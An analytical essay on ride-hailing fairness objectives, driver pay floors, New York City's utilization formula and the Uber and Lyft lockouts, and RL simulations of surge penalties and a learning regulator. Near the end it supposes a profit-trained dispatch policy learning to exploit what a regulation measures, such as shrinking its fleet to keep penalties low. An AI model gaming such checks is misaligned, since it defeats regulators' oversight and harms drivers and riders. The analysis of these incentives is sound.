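A policy can meet a limit without preventing the harm the limit is meant to prevent. In the Oxford audit, British Uber drivers' average hourly pay after the 2023 change was well above £20 when only time on trips and pickups was counted, but just below £20 when waiting time was included. A £20 floor that excluded waiting time would have had no effect on the average, while one that included it would have required higher pay or less waiting.

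Average pay per hour online can mislead too, because a platform can raise it by keeping drivers offline. In a simulation, *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) found that combining a minimum wage with lockouts at certain times raised drivers' income to about €14.20 an hour, 15% more than the same minimum wage without lockouts. Drivers who wanted to work but could not log on would have lost income without lowering that average.

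HCRide's measure of preference has a similar weakness. If the dispatcher has often sent a driver to an area she dislikes, her records may show it as one of her favourites, so asking her would be more reliable.

The platform also tends to choose how strict the limit is. Jiang and colleagues suggest that operators can change the 15% limit to suit their goals. Tang and colleagues let operators set the tolerance for late service, and DiDi sets its own subsidy cap and how far it may exceed that cap. In the two-policy example, a floor of £16 would look protective but change nothing, because policy A already meets it.

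If a platform published its multipliers along with its limits, drivers and riders could see whether a limit ever changed the policy and how much revenue the platform gave up to meet it. With a £16 floor, $\lambda$ stays at zero because the floor doesn't change the policy, whereas with a £20 floor it settles near 1.67.

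## Objectives that combine the welfare of several parties

A pay floor stops influencing a policy once pay is above it, so it doesn't reward the policy for exceeding the minimum. A platform could instead include drivers' and riders' interests in the objective, so that every gain or loss counts. The platform would then need a welfare function, a formula that combines several people's outcomes into one number.

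### Ranking the same incomes in different ways

Suppose a platform can choose between three policies, which give three drivers different incomes for the same shift.

| Policy | Incomes | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy | £30, £30, £6 | **£66** | 5,400 | £6 |
| Mixed | £26, £25, £13 | £64 | **8,450** | £13 |
| Equal | £20, £20, £20 | £60 | 8,000 | **£20** |

Top-heavy has the highest sum of incomes. Equal is best under max-min, which counts only the lowest income. Mixed is best under Nash welfare, which is the product of the incomes. Researchers often write Nash welfare as a sum of logarithms, which gives the same ranking because $\log v_1 + \log v_2 + \log v_3 = \log(v_1 v_2 v_3)$.

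Nash welfare responds to percentage changes in income. Moving from Equal to Mixed cuts one driver's income by 35% and raises the others' by 30% and 25%. The product of the three incomes rises because 0.65 × 1.30 × 1.25 is about 1.06. Moving from Mixed to Top-heavy cuts the lowest income by a further 54% and raises the other two by only 15% and 20%, so the product falls.

Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, describe how one family of formulas, called alpha-fair, links all three:

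$W_\alpha = \sum_i \dfrac{v_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$

Here $v_i$ is driver $i$'s income, and at $\alpha = 1$ the sum of logarithms replaces the formula. An extra pound for a driver earning £10 counts $2^\alpha$ times as much as one for a driver earning £20. At $\alpha = 0$ the two pounds count equally, which gives the plain sum. At $\alpha = 1$ the poorer driver's pound counts double, and as $\alpha$ grows the ranking approaches max-min. In the example, Top-heavy ranks first when $\alpha$ is below about 0.23, Mixed when it is between about 0.23 and 1.35, and Equal when it is higher.

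*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a fair welfare function should have. It should rise when somebody gains and nobody loses, and stay the same when people swap outcomes. It should also rise when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing which of them is richer. The plain sum lacks this last property because such a transfer leaves it unchanged.

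A weighted sum can favour poorer drivers, but only if the platform knows who they will be. The platform would choose Mixed if it counted the third driver's pounds between about 1.3 and 1.57 times as much as the others'. If a different driver fell behind the next week, those weights would help the wrong person. Fan and colleagues describe a similar problem at an imagined delivery company, where the policy neglects some locations, engineers raise the weights on deliveries there, and the policy then neglects other locations instead.

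### Why the software has to remember past income

Ordinary RL works because rewards add up over time, so the program can choose its next action without tracking how much a driver has already earned. Nash welfare doesn't add up in this way, so the best action can depend on past earnings.

Suppose one driver has made £40 today, another has made £10, and a £10 trip comes in. Giving the trip to the first driver raises the sum of the logarithms of their earnings by 0.22, and giving it to the second raises the sum by 0.69. If their earlier earnings were swapped, it would be better to give the trip to the first driver, even if both drivers were parked in the same places at the same time of day. A state that records only place and time would be the same in both cases.

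Using the logarithm of each trip's pay as the reward would not solve the problem, because the policy would learn to even out pay across trips instead of income across drivers. A driver who completes two £10 trips earns the same as one who completes a £1 trip and a £19 trip, but the logarithms add up to 4.6 for the first and 2.9 for the second.

The program can use the right reward if its state includes each driver's income so far. After every trip, the reward is the resulting increase in welfare (0.69 in the example), and with no discounting these increases add up to the final total. But this makes the number of states enormous. Even with incomes sorted into just ten bands, ten drivers would have ten billion possible combinations.

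Fan and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even with exact information about what each action will do. Their proof uses a problem already known to be hard, allocating indivisible items among people who value them differently. If the items arrive one at a time and the program must give each to somebody, the problem is a lot like dispatch.

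They also offer a practical approximation, a version of Q-learning that stores a list of expected future rewards for each action, with one entry per person. It adds these predictions to what each person has received so far and picks the action with the highest total welfare. In two simulated environments, it outperformed weighted sums and a version that ignored past rewards.

### Average incomes and actual incomes

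A policy that looks fair on average can still be unfair every day. Suppose a "lottery" policy picks one of two drivers at random each morning. That driver makes £200 and the other makes £20, so each expects £110. An "even" policy gives both drivers £100. Nash welfare can be expressed in pounds as the square root of the product of the two incomes. It is £110 for the lottery and £100 for the even policy if calculated from expected incomes, but £63 for the lottery and still £100 for the even policy if calculated from actual daily earnings.

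*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes calculating welfare from expected outcomes as the standard approach. Fan and colleagues prefer to use actual outcomes, because a policy that is unfair in every episode can still look fair when outcomes are averaged across episodes.

But the answer also depends on how long an episode lasts. Over 25 working days, the lottery's good and bad mornings partly cancel out. Its average Nash welfare, calculated from the drivers' actual monthly incomes, is now higher than the even policy's, at about £2,710 compared with £2,500, although each driver still makes less than £2,500 in about a third of months. The monthly figure is more relevant for drivers who can save, while the daily figure matters more for a driver who pays for tomorrow's fuel out of today's earnings.

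Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that a single decision problem can involve harms on several timescales. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, which can injure them through one large dose, a month of moderate doses or years of small ones. Planning for each kind of harm alone gives a different schedule, and planning for all three together gives yet another. Mertens and colleagues say existing methods each handle only one timescale.

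The welfare of expected incomes is at least much easier to maximize. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Each driver's expected income is then a simple sum over these frequencies, so finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare is a single optimization problem.

Tu and colleagues found an even simpler solution for drivers who are identical in the model. The platform can maximize the drivers' average income and share out the good and bad assignments at random. This works for a broad class of welfare functions that includes the average, Nash welfare and max-min. In the opening example, the platform would use Top-heavy and draw lots for the £6 place. Every driver's expected income would be £22, compared with £20 under Equal, so the lottery is better even under max-min. But one driver would still go home with £6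 after each shift. The calculation would be the same if the platform drew lots once a year instead of once a shift, even though the same driver would then be poor all year.

Real drivers also differ in where they live, when they work and which trips they can take, so random assignment would not give them all the same expected income. Tu and colleagues leave these differences for later work.

### What fairness cost in simulations

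In *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform*, Kang, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained a multi-objective Q-learning system on taxi trips in Manhattan from March 2016. A driver's score for a trip was its length minus the distance to the pickup. The objective was the drivers' total score minus a penalty for the variance in scores between drivers. The system also forecast requests, because an allocation that is equal after two days can become unequal on the third.

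The published totals and averages imply 20 drivers. The table compares the system with the best of three earlier fairness methods, a greedy method with the same objective, and the same system without the variance penalty.

| Method | Total score | Lowest driver | Average | Highest driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues' system | 95,824 | 4,566 | 4,791 | 5,932 |
| Best earlier method | 85,924 | 3,451 | 4,296 | 4,674 |
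| Greedy method | −1,514,736 | −75,804 | −75,737 | −75,654 |
| Their system without the penalty | 2,194,901 | Not given | 109,745 | Not given |

The system beat the earlier methods on both total score and variance. But the last row shows that the penalty cut the total score by about 96%. The published variance for that row implies that at least 17 of the 20 drivers would have scored higher without the penalty than the best-off driver did with it. Kang and colleagues note that the version without the penalty has the highest total, but don't discuss the size of the gap.

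Unlike an alpha-fair function, an objective with a variance penalty can rise when a change harms some drivers and helps nobody. If three drivers earn £30, £30 and £20, the total minus the variance is 80 − 22.2, or 57.8. Taking £10 from each of the first two raises it to 60.

Kang and colleagues also set the weight on the penalty to 1 "to indicate no preference", together with a scaling factor of 0.6, but the effect of that weight depends on the unit of distance because variance is in squared units. Switching from metres to kilometres would divide the scores by a thousand and their variance by a million, so with the same weight the penalty would matter a thousand times less relative to the scores.

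Fairness was much cheaper in Makhdomi and Gillani (2024), *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing*, which used dynamic programming instead of RL to recommend routes to drivers in simulations of New York and Washington, DC. Its stated objective is a weighted form of Nash welfare:

$\max \sum_i w_i \log u_i$

where $u_i$ is a driver's hourly earnings and $w_i$ reflects demand during the hours she works. In practice, the system approximates this with two rules. Drivers with low earnings get their routes first, and the system sends the lowest-earning 70% to busier areas nearby.

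Total earnings rose and inequality fell as the system sent more drivers to better areas, until it was moving about 70% of them. Beyond that point, it was also moving the best-paid drivers, and both measures got worse. Fairness and efficiency improved together because many low earners had been driving around empty while riders elsewhere waited for a car. Moving these drivers could plausibly help both drivers and riders, but the earnings formula subtracts only the cost of carrying riders, at 13 cents a mile, and leaves out the empty miles to the new area. Average waits also started to rise once the system was moving more than 40% of drivers, because riders in quiet areas had fewer cars nearby. Because of its demand weights, the objective also allows lower hourly pay for people who work in quiet hours.

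Tu and colleagues tested deep RL in a simulator based on New York taxi records, with 60 to 300 taxis in 15 zones. The policy set prices, matched riders and moved empty taxis. Its objective combined the platform's commission with a measure of driver welfare. That measure puts half of the weight on the lowest income, a quarter on the next lowest, and so on, so the five lowest incomes carry about 97% of the weight. The policy scored 19% to 26% higher than a method that also learned prices but planned dispatch one step at a time.

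A simple rule that gave the lowest-paid drivers priority scored 38% below the RL policy with 60 taxis. Tu and colleagues conclude that a fair dispatch rule cannot make up for uncoordinated prices. But the comparison is weak evidence about the rule itself, because the rule ran with a fixed price multiplier of 5.10, while the RL policy averaged 3.04, and the rule served fewer than half as many orders.

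A smaller test isolates the effect of sharing work evenly. The researchers kept the number of taxis doing each job the same, but either chose the taxis at random or always started with those at the top of the list. In this setting, choosing at random clearly raised the measure that favours low earners and barely changed the drivers' average.

Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, studied a case in which fairness and profit conflict more directly. Some riders cancel when they see a driver's name and photo, and one report they cite put Black drivers' earnings at $13.96 an hour, compared with $16.08 for other drivers. A platform can avoid cancellations by giving riders the drivers they favour, but this takes work away from other drivers. Xu and Xu's fairness goal is to raise the lowest rate of matches per driver in any group. With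 equal weight on profit and fairness, their algorithm guarantees about 23% of the theoretical maximum for each. No algorithm can guarantee more than 51% of either. These are worst-case limits, so fairness may usually reduce profit far less. Groups with equal numbers of matches can also earn different amounts if one group gets shorter trips.

### Equal incomes can still be low

Drivers can be equally badly off, yet many of these studies treat a small gap between drivers as a sign that they are doing well. Under the greedy method in Kang and colleagues' study, the 20 drivers had almost identical scores, but all of them travelled much farther to reach riders than they did carrying them. The researchers observe that an outcome in which nobody earns anything would count as perfectly fair.

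Tu and colleagues' results for a four-zone area show a milder version of this. As the fleet grew from 10 taxis to 60, average driver welfare fell by 36%. Drivers remained almost equally well off throughout, with the welfare measure that favours low earners staying within 4% of the average.

A platform can also make drivers' earnings more equal by taking money from every driver. In this example, riders pay £90 in total both before and after the change.

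| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' incomes | £24, £21, £18 | £17, £17, £17 |
| Platform's share | £27 (30%) | £39 (43%) |
| Variance of incomes | 6 | 0 |
| Lowest income | £18 | £17 |
| Nash welfare (cube root of the product) | £20.86 | £17 |

The change is an improvement when measured by variance but a loss under both Nash welfare and max-min, which is a good reason to prefer them to measures of inequality. But that protection can disappear when the platform adds its own income to the objective. The platform gains £12 while Nash welfare falls by £3.86, so the combined objective still rises unless driver welfare has a weight of more than about 3.1.

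Tu and colleagues give driver welfare a weight of 1, but their formula adds up the platform's commission over all trips and measures driver welfare as the income of a typical driver. With 300 taxis, one more dollar for the platform counts as much as $300 more for the drivers, or one dollar each. The model's commission rate is fixed, so the platform cannot gain by cutting the drivers' percentage. But only drivers pay for empty driving, and the objective gives that cost very little weight.

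In the method proposed in *Dynamic Car Dispatching and Pricing* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), drivers receive all the fare income, so the platform cannot increase its share. The method also requires that drivers who start from the same place at the same time do equally well, and that riders who take the same trip pay the same fare. Riders may not be better off, because fares are still set to maximize income minus driving costs. They can face the same markup as under a profit-maximizing platform, with the money going to drivers instead.

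An objective could target adequate pay directly by counting the drivers who earn above some threshold. Tu and colleagues exclude such counts because they change in jumps, which makes them hard to optimize gradually. Counting drivers this way can also reward a policy for neglecting the poorest. With a threshold of £25, two drivers count under Top-heavy and none under Equal. A floor for each driver, as described in the previous section, avoids this neglect if the platform can meet it.

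### Comparing minutes with money

Fairness between riders usually concerns waiting, and here too an objective that rewards evenness can favor longer waits for everyone. The reward in HCRide, the dispatcher that limits trips to areas drivers dislike, penalizes both long waits and waits that differ from a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is six minutes and the two penalties have equal weight. The reward per order is −3 if everyone in an area waits six minutes but −4 if everyone waits four, because Jiang and colleagues' formula also penalizes waits shorter than the benchmark.

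Waiting times also exclude riders whose trips never happen. Kang and colleagues cite research that found higher cancellation rates for riders with darker skin. A welfare function could count completed trips for each group of riders, but the platform would need to know which group each rider belonged to.

Combining the welfare of riders and drivers is harder because their outcomes are measured in different units. Suppose one policy gives a rider a four-minute wait and a driver £12, while another gives an eight-minute wait and £15. A weighted sum needs a price for each minute of waiting, and the first policy scores higher only if that price is above 75p. The platform could estimate the price from what riders pay to save time. But wealthier riders will generally pay more, so if the platform estimated a separate price for each rider, the policy would learn to make poorer riders wait longer.

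Nash welfare multiplies the parties' benefits together. Fan and colleagues point out that changing the units of one person's outcome does not affect which policy has the highest product, so the platform can use minutes, seconds or pounds without choosing an exchange rate. But a wait is a cost, so the platform has to choose a benchmark to turn it into a benefit, and that choice can change which policy is selected, just as a choice of weights can. If the benefit is the time saved compared with a ten-minute wait, the products are 6 × 12 = 72 for the shorter wait and 2 × 15 = 30 for the longer one, so the shorter wait is selected. Compared with a 30-minute wait, the products are 26 × 12 = 312 and 22 × 15 = 330, so the longer wait is selected.

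The result also depends on who counts as a party. In the first section's example, a trip was worth £20 to the rider and cost the driver £10, so the total surplus was £10 however the fare and pay divided it. With the rider, driver and platform as three parties, Nash welfare is highest when each gets £3.33, which means a fare of £16.67 and pay of £13.33. Now suppose there are 1,000 such trips, each with a different rider and driver. If riders and drivers count as two groups alongside the platform, the platform gets a third of the £10,000 surplus, or £3,333. If every person counts separately, there are 2,001 parties and the platform gets about £5 in total to cover its insurance, software and staff. A workable weight for the platform probably lies between these two, but no formula can supply it, so there is a case for asking drivers and riders.

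## Pay floors, surge caps and penalties imposed by regulators

Regulators can change how much a platform earns from each choice by setting minimum driver pay, capping fares or fining poor service. A reinforcement learning policy trained on profit will then learn to avoid the choices that have become expensive. This works without adding drivers' or riders' welfare to the policy's objective, where the platform could later remove it.

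In the earlier pay example, a rider pays $20, drivers' reservation pay ranges from $6 to $16, and the most profitable single offer is $13. Suppose the law sets a minimum of $14.

| What the platform knows | Offers | Trips that go ahead | Platform | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $14 | 80% (was 70%) | $4.80 (was $4.90) | $3.20 (was $2.45) |
| Each driver's exact reservation pay | $14, or her reservation pay if higher | 100% (as before) | $5.80 (was $9.00) | $3.20 (was $0) |

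A platform that knows nothing about individual drivers loses only 10 cents per request under the pay floor, because the higher offer also fills more trips. The floor has a much larger effect if the platform tailors its offers to individual drivers, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the platform is doing so.

Riders would probably bear part of the cost. In the earlier fare example, a trip cost the platform $12 and the best fare was $21. Paying the driver $2 more raises the best fare to $22 and cuts the share of riders who travel from 45% to 40%.

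A fine deters a company only if the regulator catches enough breaches. If breaking a rule earns $g$, and the regulator catches a share $q$ of breaches and fines each one it catches $F$, then breaking the rule is profitable whenever $g > qF$. With a gain of $40 and a fine of $500, breaking the rule is profitable if the regulator catches fewer than 8% of breaches. Fines also arrive months after the breach, so training a policy on each day's trips will not link a fine to the choice that caused it unless engineers subtract the expected fine from the reward. The expected fine then works like the multiplier in constrained training.

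A profit-trained policy also responds to what the rule measures, which may differ from what the regulator wants. Uber and Lyft adapted to a New York City pay rule in this way. No public evidence suggests that the companies used RL to make those decisions, but training a policy on long-run profit would have created the same incentive.

### New York City's pay formula

New York was the first American city to set minimum pay for app drivers. West Hawaii Today's *Uber and Lyft found a loophole in a driver pay law* (2024), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the city acted after finding that 85% of these drivers earned less than the minimum wage. The rules took effect in February 2019. According to UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023), the original standard was meant to give drivers at least $27.86 an hour, or $17.22 after expenses.

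The Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the city's regulator, sets a minimum for each trip:

$w_{\min} = \dfrac{c_m}{U_m} \times \text{miles} + \dfrac{c_t}{U_t} \times \text{minutes}$

Here $c_m$ is a driver's cost per mile and $c_t$ is the basic pay per minute. $U_m$ is the share of drivers' miles driven with a passenger, and $U_t$ is the share of their online time spent with one. Dividing by these shares raises the pay for each trip to cover the empty miles and minutes that go with it. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) sets $U_m$ at 68.5% and $U_t$ at 53.3%.

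NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026) gives the rates from March 1, 2026, with utilization already included, as $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute for an ordinary car. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes must therefore pay at least

$7.5 \times 1.283 + 30 \times 0.681 = \$30.05$

Without the utilization adjustment the minimum would be about $17.48, so the other $12.57 is for driving and waiting without a passenger.

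If utilization rose to 60% and the TLC updated $U_t$ to match, the payment for those 30 minutes would fall from $20.43 to $18.15. The average driver's basic pay for time would still be about $21.78 per hour online, because she would carry passengers for more of each hour. The company would pay less per trip, which gives it a reason to keep drivers busy. The economists who evaluated the formula for the city in 2018 expected companies to do this mainly by taking on fewer new drivers.

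### How lockouts raised measured utilization

Until 2025, the formula used one utilization rate of 58% for both miles and minutes. Each January the TLC calculated the actual rate for the previous year across all companies. The formula kept using 58% unless the actual rate was below 53%, in which case the actual rate replaced it for a year from March. A fall from 53% to just below it would therefore have raised minimum pay by about 9%.

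Suppose drivers are online for 100,000 hours and carry passengers for 52,000 of them. Utilization is 52%, and minimum pay will rise by 11.5%. If the companies log drivers off for 2,000 of the waiting hours, those hours no longer count, even though the drivers may still be sitting in their cars. Utilization becomes 52,000 out of 98,000, or 53.1%, and minimum pay does not rise.

The actual rate was close to the threshold, at 53.3% between May 2023 and April 2024, the 12 months before the lockouts. Uber began locking drivers out of its app in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024), and Lyft followed. The TLC says the companies had also restricted access in 2019.

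Only the companies had full records of the lockouts, so Bloomberg asked drivers for screenshots. In GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, a Bloomberg reporter describes collecting more than 7,300 screenshots from nearly 900 drivers in three weeks. Lockouts happened at nearly every hour of the day. Uber locked drivers out 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access. Bloomberg also checked prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes and found more than 430 lockouts near places where surge pricing was in effect.

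Uber said that it restricted access "at times of low demand", but the surge data are evidence against that explanation. The screenshots came from volunteers, so they cannot show what share of drivers the lockouts affected. Surge pricing increased after nearly half of the lockouts near surge zones, which could mean that removing drivers made shortages worse or that demand was already rising.

Both companies blamed the rule. Uber told Bloomberg that its only other choice was to remove drivers from the app. Michael Reich, an economist who helped design the formula, called the lockouts an effort to "game the formula". Because the rate applied to the whole industry, each company also benefited from the other's lockouts. In the summer of 2024 the city brokered a deal to end them, but a drivers' union told amNewYork that Uber had agreed to stop only if Lyft locked out more drivers. Uber stopped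 in early September, but Lyft was still locking drivers out in December. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, began investigating whether the two had illegally coordinated to limit pay.

### What the lockouts cost drivers

One driver told The New York Times that his earnings on a weekend day fell from as much as $350 to less than $200. In a survey of more than 5,000 drivers by the Independent Drivers Guild, a union, 67% said they had lost at least $5,000 between late May and early December. Uber replied that drivers on average had earned more, worked longer and completed more trips than a year earlier. It also cited city data in which full-time drivers' pay was higher in every month from May to October than in the same month of 2023.

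Both accounts could be accurate. The drivers who lost most were the most likely to answer a union survey. If the apps locked drivers out for long enough, those drivers may no longer have counted as full-time and would then have dropped out of the city's average. The city had also raised pay per trip by 3.49% in February 2024.

The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024) warned that inflated utilization could cost drivers more than $1 billion a year. The loss was probably large, but $1 billion looks high. It would be about $4.18 for each of the 239 million trips that Uber and Lyft provided in 2024. At the rates that applied in spring 2025, the minimum for the 30-minute trip was $28.76, and a utilization rate just under 53% would have added about $2.71. Adding $4.18 would have required a rate of about 50.6%.

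### The 2025 rule changes

The TLC's new rules, adopted in June 2025, fixed the two utilization rates at their pre-lockout levels. Changing them requires a new rule and public comment, so locking drivers out no longer automatically lowers the next year's minimum pay. The rules also require companies to give 72 hours' notice before keeping a driver off the app for a day, and to let a driver who has logged on stay on for at least 16 hours. Each breach carries a $500 fine.

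Using separate rates for miles and minutes also changed which trips pay well. Drivers cover less distance while waiting, so they have a passenger for 68.5% of their miles but 53.3% of their time. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* shows that on August 1, 2025, the minimum per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241, while the minimum per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659. The minimum for the 30-minute trip rose by 32 cents, but it fell for any trip faster than about 19 miles an hour. For a 15-mile trip that takes 25 minutes, it fell by about $1.25.

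The TLC also raised its estimate of driving costs, after surveying drivers and arguing with the companies over the value of used cars. The new figure of 85 cents a mile is an average of about 75 cents for drivers who own a petrol car and $1.03 for those who rent one, with separate figures for electric cars. It therefore doesn't cover the per-mile costs of renters, who make up about 30% of drivers.

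Fixed rates remove the incentive to manipulate utilization, but they leave drivers unprotected if utilization really falls. If it dropped to 45%, the average driver's basic pay for time would fall from $21.78 to about $18.39 per hour online. Under the old rule, minimum pay would have risen the following March to make up for this, but now drivers have to wait for the TLC to act.

New York City also limits the number of for-hire vehicles, which slows the entry of new drivers that can otherwise cancel out a pay rise. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission issues new for-hire licenses only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, with few exceptions, according to its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). About 103,600 licensed vehicles were in good standing in February 2026, down from 120,126 in August 2019. The limit also keeps people out of the work. City Limits reported that Uber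 had stopped taking new drivers in the city and that Lyft had a waiting list.

Companies have some ways around the access rules. A company may lock drivers out if it gives notice, and it may remove a driver without notice for refusing too many trips, which makes it riskier to hold out for better pay. A driver can also be logged in for 16 hours and be offered few trips, because the rule covers access to the app and not dispatch. In August 2026, the owner of a wheelchair-accessible vehicle complained in a public comment to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission about lockouts and about getting only short, low-paying trips. A dispatch policy trained to maximize profit could assign trips this way without locking anyone out, though one complaint is not evidence of a breach.

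### Earnings, fares and the position in December 2026

In budget testimony, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) put full-time app drivers' median pay at about $61 an hour before taxes and expenses, up from $46 in 2019. This probably counts only time with a passenger, since the late-2025 minimum for the 30-minute trip is about $58 per hour with a passenger. At 53.3% utilization, $61 would then be about $32.50 per hour online. Median pay rose by 33%, while the minimum for the same trip rose by 26.3% between 2019 and 2025, largely to keep up with prices and drivers' expenses.

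Drivers' median gross earnings were roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week between February 2025 and January 2026. According to the license review, that range is consistent with levels since 2021, with a modest recent rise. Inflation over those years suggests that real weekly earnings have not grown and may have fallen, though some drivers may be working fewer hours.

The evidence on fares is weaker. Brad Lander, the comptroller who criticized the lockouts, says the original law raised pay without significantly raising prices or waits, but he also sponsored it. Lyft predicted that the 2025 changes would raise prices and reduce rides. Trips on Uber and Lyft rose from about 239 million in 2024 to 243 million in 2025. The average wait rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 minutes a year later, still within its usual range. Neither figure shows what fares and demand would have been without the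 rules.

Uber can also serve riders without using its own drivers. In one recent month, it forwarded more than 800,000 Manhattan requests to taxis, whose drivers work under separate fare rules. The TLC suggests that this keeps Uber's drivers available in the outer boroughs, and does not link the practice to the pay formula. But a dispatch policy that could choose between taxis and Uber's drivers would learn to send each request wherever the platform kept more money.

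As of December 2026, the March rates remain in force. On November 19, Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates to the TLC's board, but the City Council has not yet confirmed them. In *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mamdani says the nominees will work with the TLC's chair, Midori Valdivia, to secure fairer pay. A union leader quoted there argues that the TLC cannot use its powers over the companies without a full board. A full board matters more now that changing the utilization rates requires a new rule.

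Uber and Lyft are also fighting a New York City law on removing drivers from their apps. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* describes it as a ban on removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. The companies argue that the law would force them to keep dangerous drivers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). A district court has blocked the law, and unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block.

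Food couriers have their own pay floor, and they too face removal from the apps. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes a city report that found their wages were higher but their work was still unsafe and unpredictable.

### Surge penalties on a simulated operator

Managers responded to regulation with lockouts. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined how an RL policy itself adapts to regulation, using a simulated company with 850 driverless cars in southern Manhattan. The simulation used taxi records from one afternoon and evening in September 2013 and divided the area into 12 regions. Every three minutes, the policy set a price level for each region and decided where to send empty cars. Its reward was fares minus operating costs and penalties. Travelers chose between a car and public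 transport based on price and travel time, and gave up on a car after waiting more than six minutes.

The surge penalty applied to any price more than 20% above the historical fare, and the operator paid it for every traveler who saw that price. Suppose the usual fare is $12 and the operator considers charging 30% above it instead of 20%. If 70% of travelers accept, the extra $1.20 brings in 84 cents per traveler. At the highest penalty level, the operator pays $1 per traveler, so the increase loses money even if it causes no one to switch to the subway.

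| Penalty level | $0 | $1 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelers offered excessive fares | 22% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| Operator's reward | $129,500 | $128,700 | $127,000 | $126,500 |
| Penalties paid | $0 | $230 | $170 | $28 |
| Trips served | 16,157 | 16,374 | 16,652 | 16,609 |
| Travelers who gave up waiting | 309 | 379 | 601 | 667 |

The highest penalty nearly eliminated excessive fares. The operator paid almost nothing in penalties because it changed its prices, and its reward fell by 2.3%. Total traveler utility, which measures fares and travel time in dollars, improved by $6,700, or about 30 cents per traveler.

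But the number of travelers who gave up waiting for a car more than doubled. In the evening about 97% of the fleet was already busy, so lower prices brought in requests that the operator could not serve. High prices had been rationing the cars, and now waiting partly did so instead. Several regions became worse off at certain hours, often those where travelers had already been doing badly. In the quieter afternoon, most travelers simply got cheaper rides.

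The results probably misstate how a real operator would respond. The policy cut prices even in places where it had not been surging, apparently because heavy penalties early in training had made it too cautious. At the $1 and $5 penalty levels, a policy trained without the penalty earned slightly more when subject to it than the policy trained with it. A company that trained its policy better might give up less profit and pass less on to travelers. The model also matches people only with cars in their own region and ignores the drive to the pickup, so it leaves out the wild goose chases described earlier and may understate the harm of a cap at busy times.

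### A regulator that learns

Kügler and colleagues also tested penalties that the operator had to pay whenever its cars served fewer than 60% of all travelers in a region. The total included people who took the subway, so the operator couldn't meet the target by charging so much that few people asked for a car. At the maximum rate of $200, serving only 45% of a region's travelers cost the operator $30 every three minutes.

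In one version the penalty was the same everywhere all day. In another, a second RL policy acted as the regulator and reset each region's penalty every hour, using only recent service rates and its own previous penalties. Its reward was

$R = -\sum_{t}\sum_i \left( \dfrac{\delta_{i,t}}{0.6} + \mu\,\dfrac{\phi_{i,t}}{200} \right)$

where $\delta_{i,t}$ is the shortfall below 60% in region $i$ at time $t$, $\phi_{i,t}$ is the penalty rate, and $\mu$ is the weight on keeping penalties low. The formula counts penalty rates instead of payments because an operator that complies pays nothing, however high the rate.

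| Weight on low penalties ($\mu$) | Learning regulator | Fixed penalty with the same average | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −184 | −184 | −164 |
| 0.1 | −124 | −147 | −164 |
| 0.05 | −119 | −133 | −164 |
| 0.01 | −96 | −98 | −164 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The learning regulator had its clearest advantage at the two middle weights on keeping penalties low, where it beat the matching fixed penalty by 15.6% and 10.5%. When that weight was high, having no penalty was better. When it was very low, the maximum fixed penalty scored −95, slightly better than the learning regulator.

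The comparison also favors the learning regulator in two ways. Apart from zero and the maximum, Kügler and colleagues tested only fixed penalties that matched the learning regulator's average penalty, so another fixed level might have scored higher. They kept the version of the learning system that was best for the regulator, but under fixed penalties they kept the version that was best for the operator.

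The learning regulator set high penalties in the early afternoon, when the operator had spare cars, and the operator cut prices in the neglected southern regions and sent more cars there. The regulator lowered the penalties in the evening, when the operator could do little more. The operator then mainly shifted the shortage between regions, and service improved in two of the southern regions but got worse in another.

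Under the strongest learned penalties, regions missed the target in 16% of cases, down from 26%. The operator's reward fell by about $12,100, of which about $9,200 was penalty payments, and travelers gained $7,300. At a weight of 0.1, expanding the fleet from 850 to 1,250 cars also reduced the share of missed targets from 19% to 9%.

Fleet size is also the most likely way for a real operator to exploit such a regulator. The simulation fixes the number of cars, but a real company chooses how many to run. If the regulator lowers penalties whenever cars are scarce, a policy that also controlled the fleet could learn to save money by keeping it small. The model doesn't include drivers, so we can't draw conclusions about their pay from its results.

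### What each rule requires

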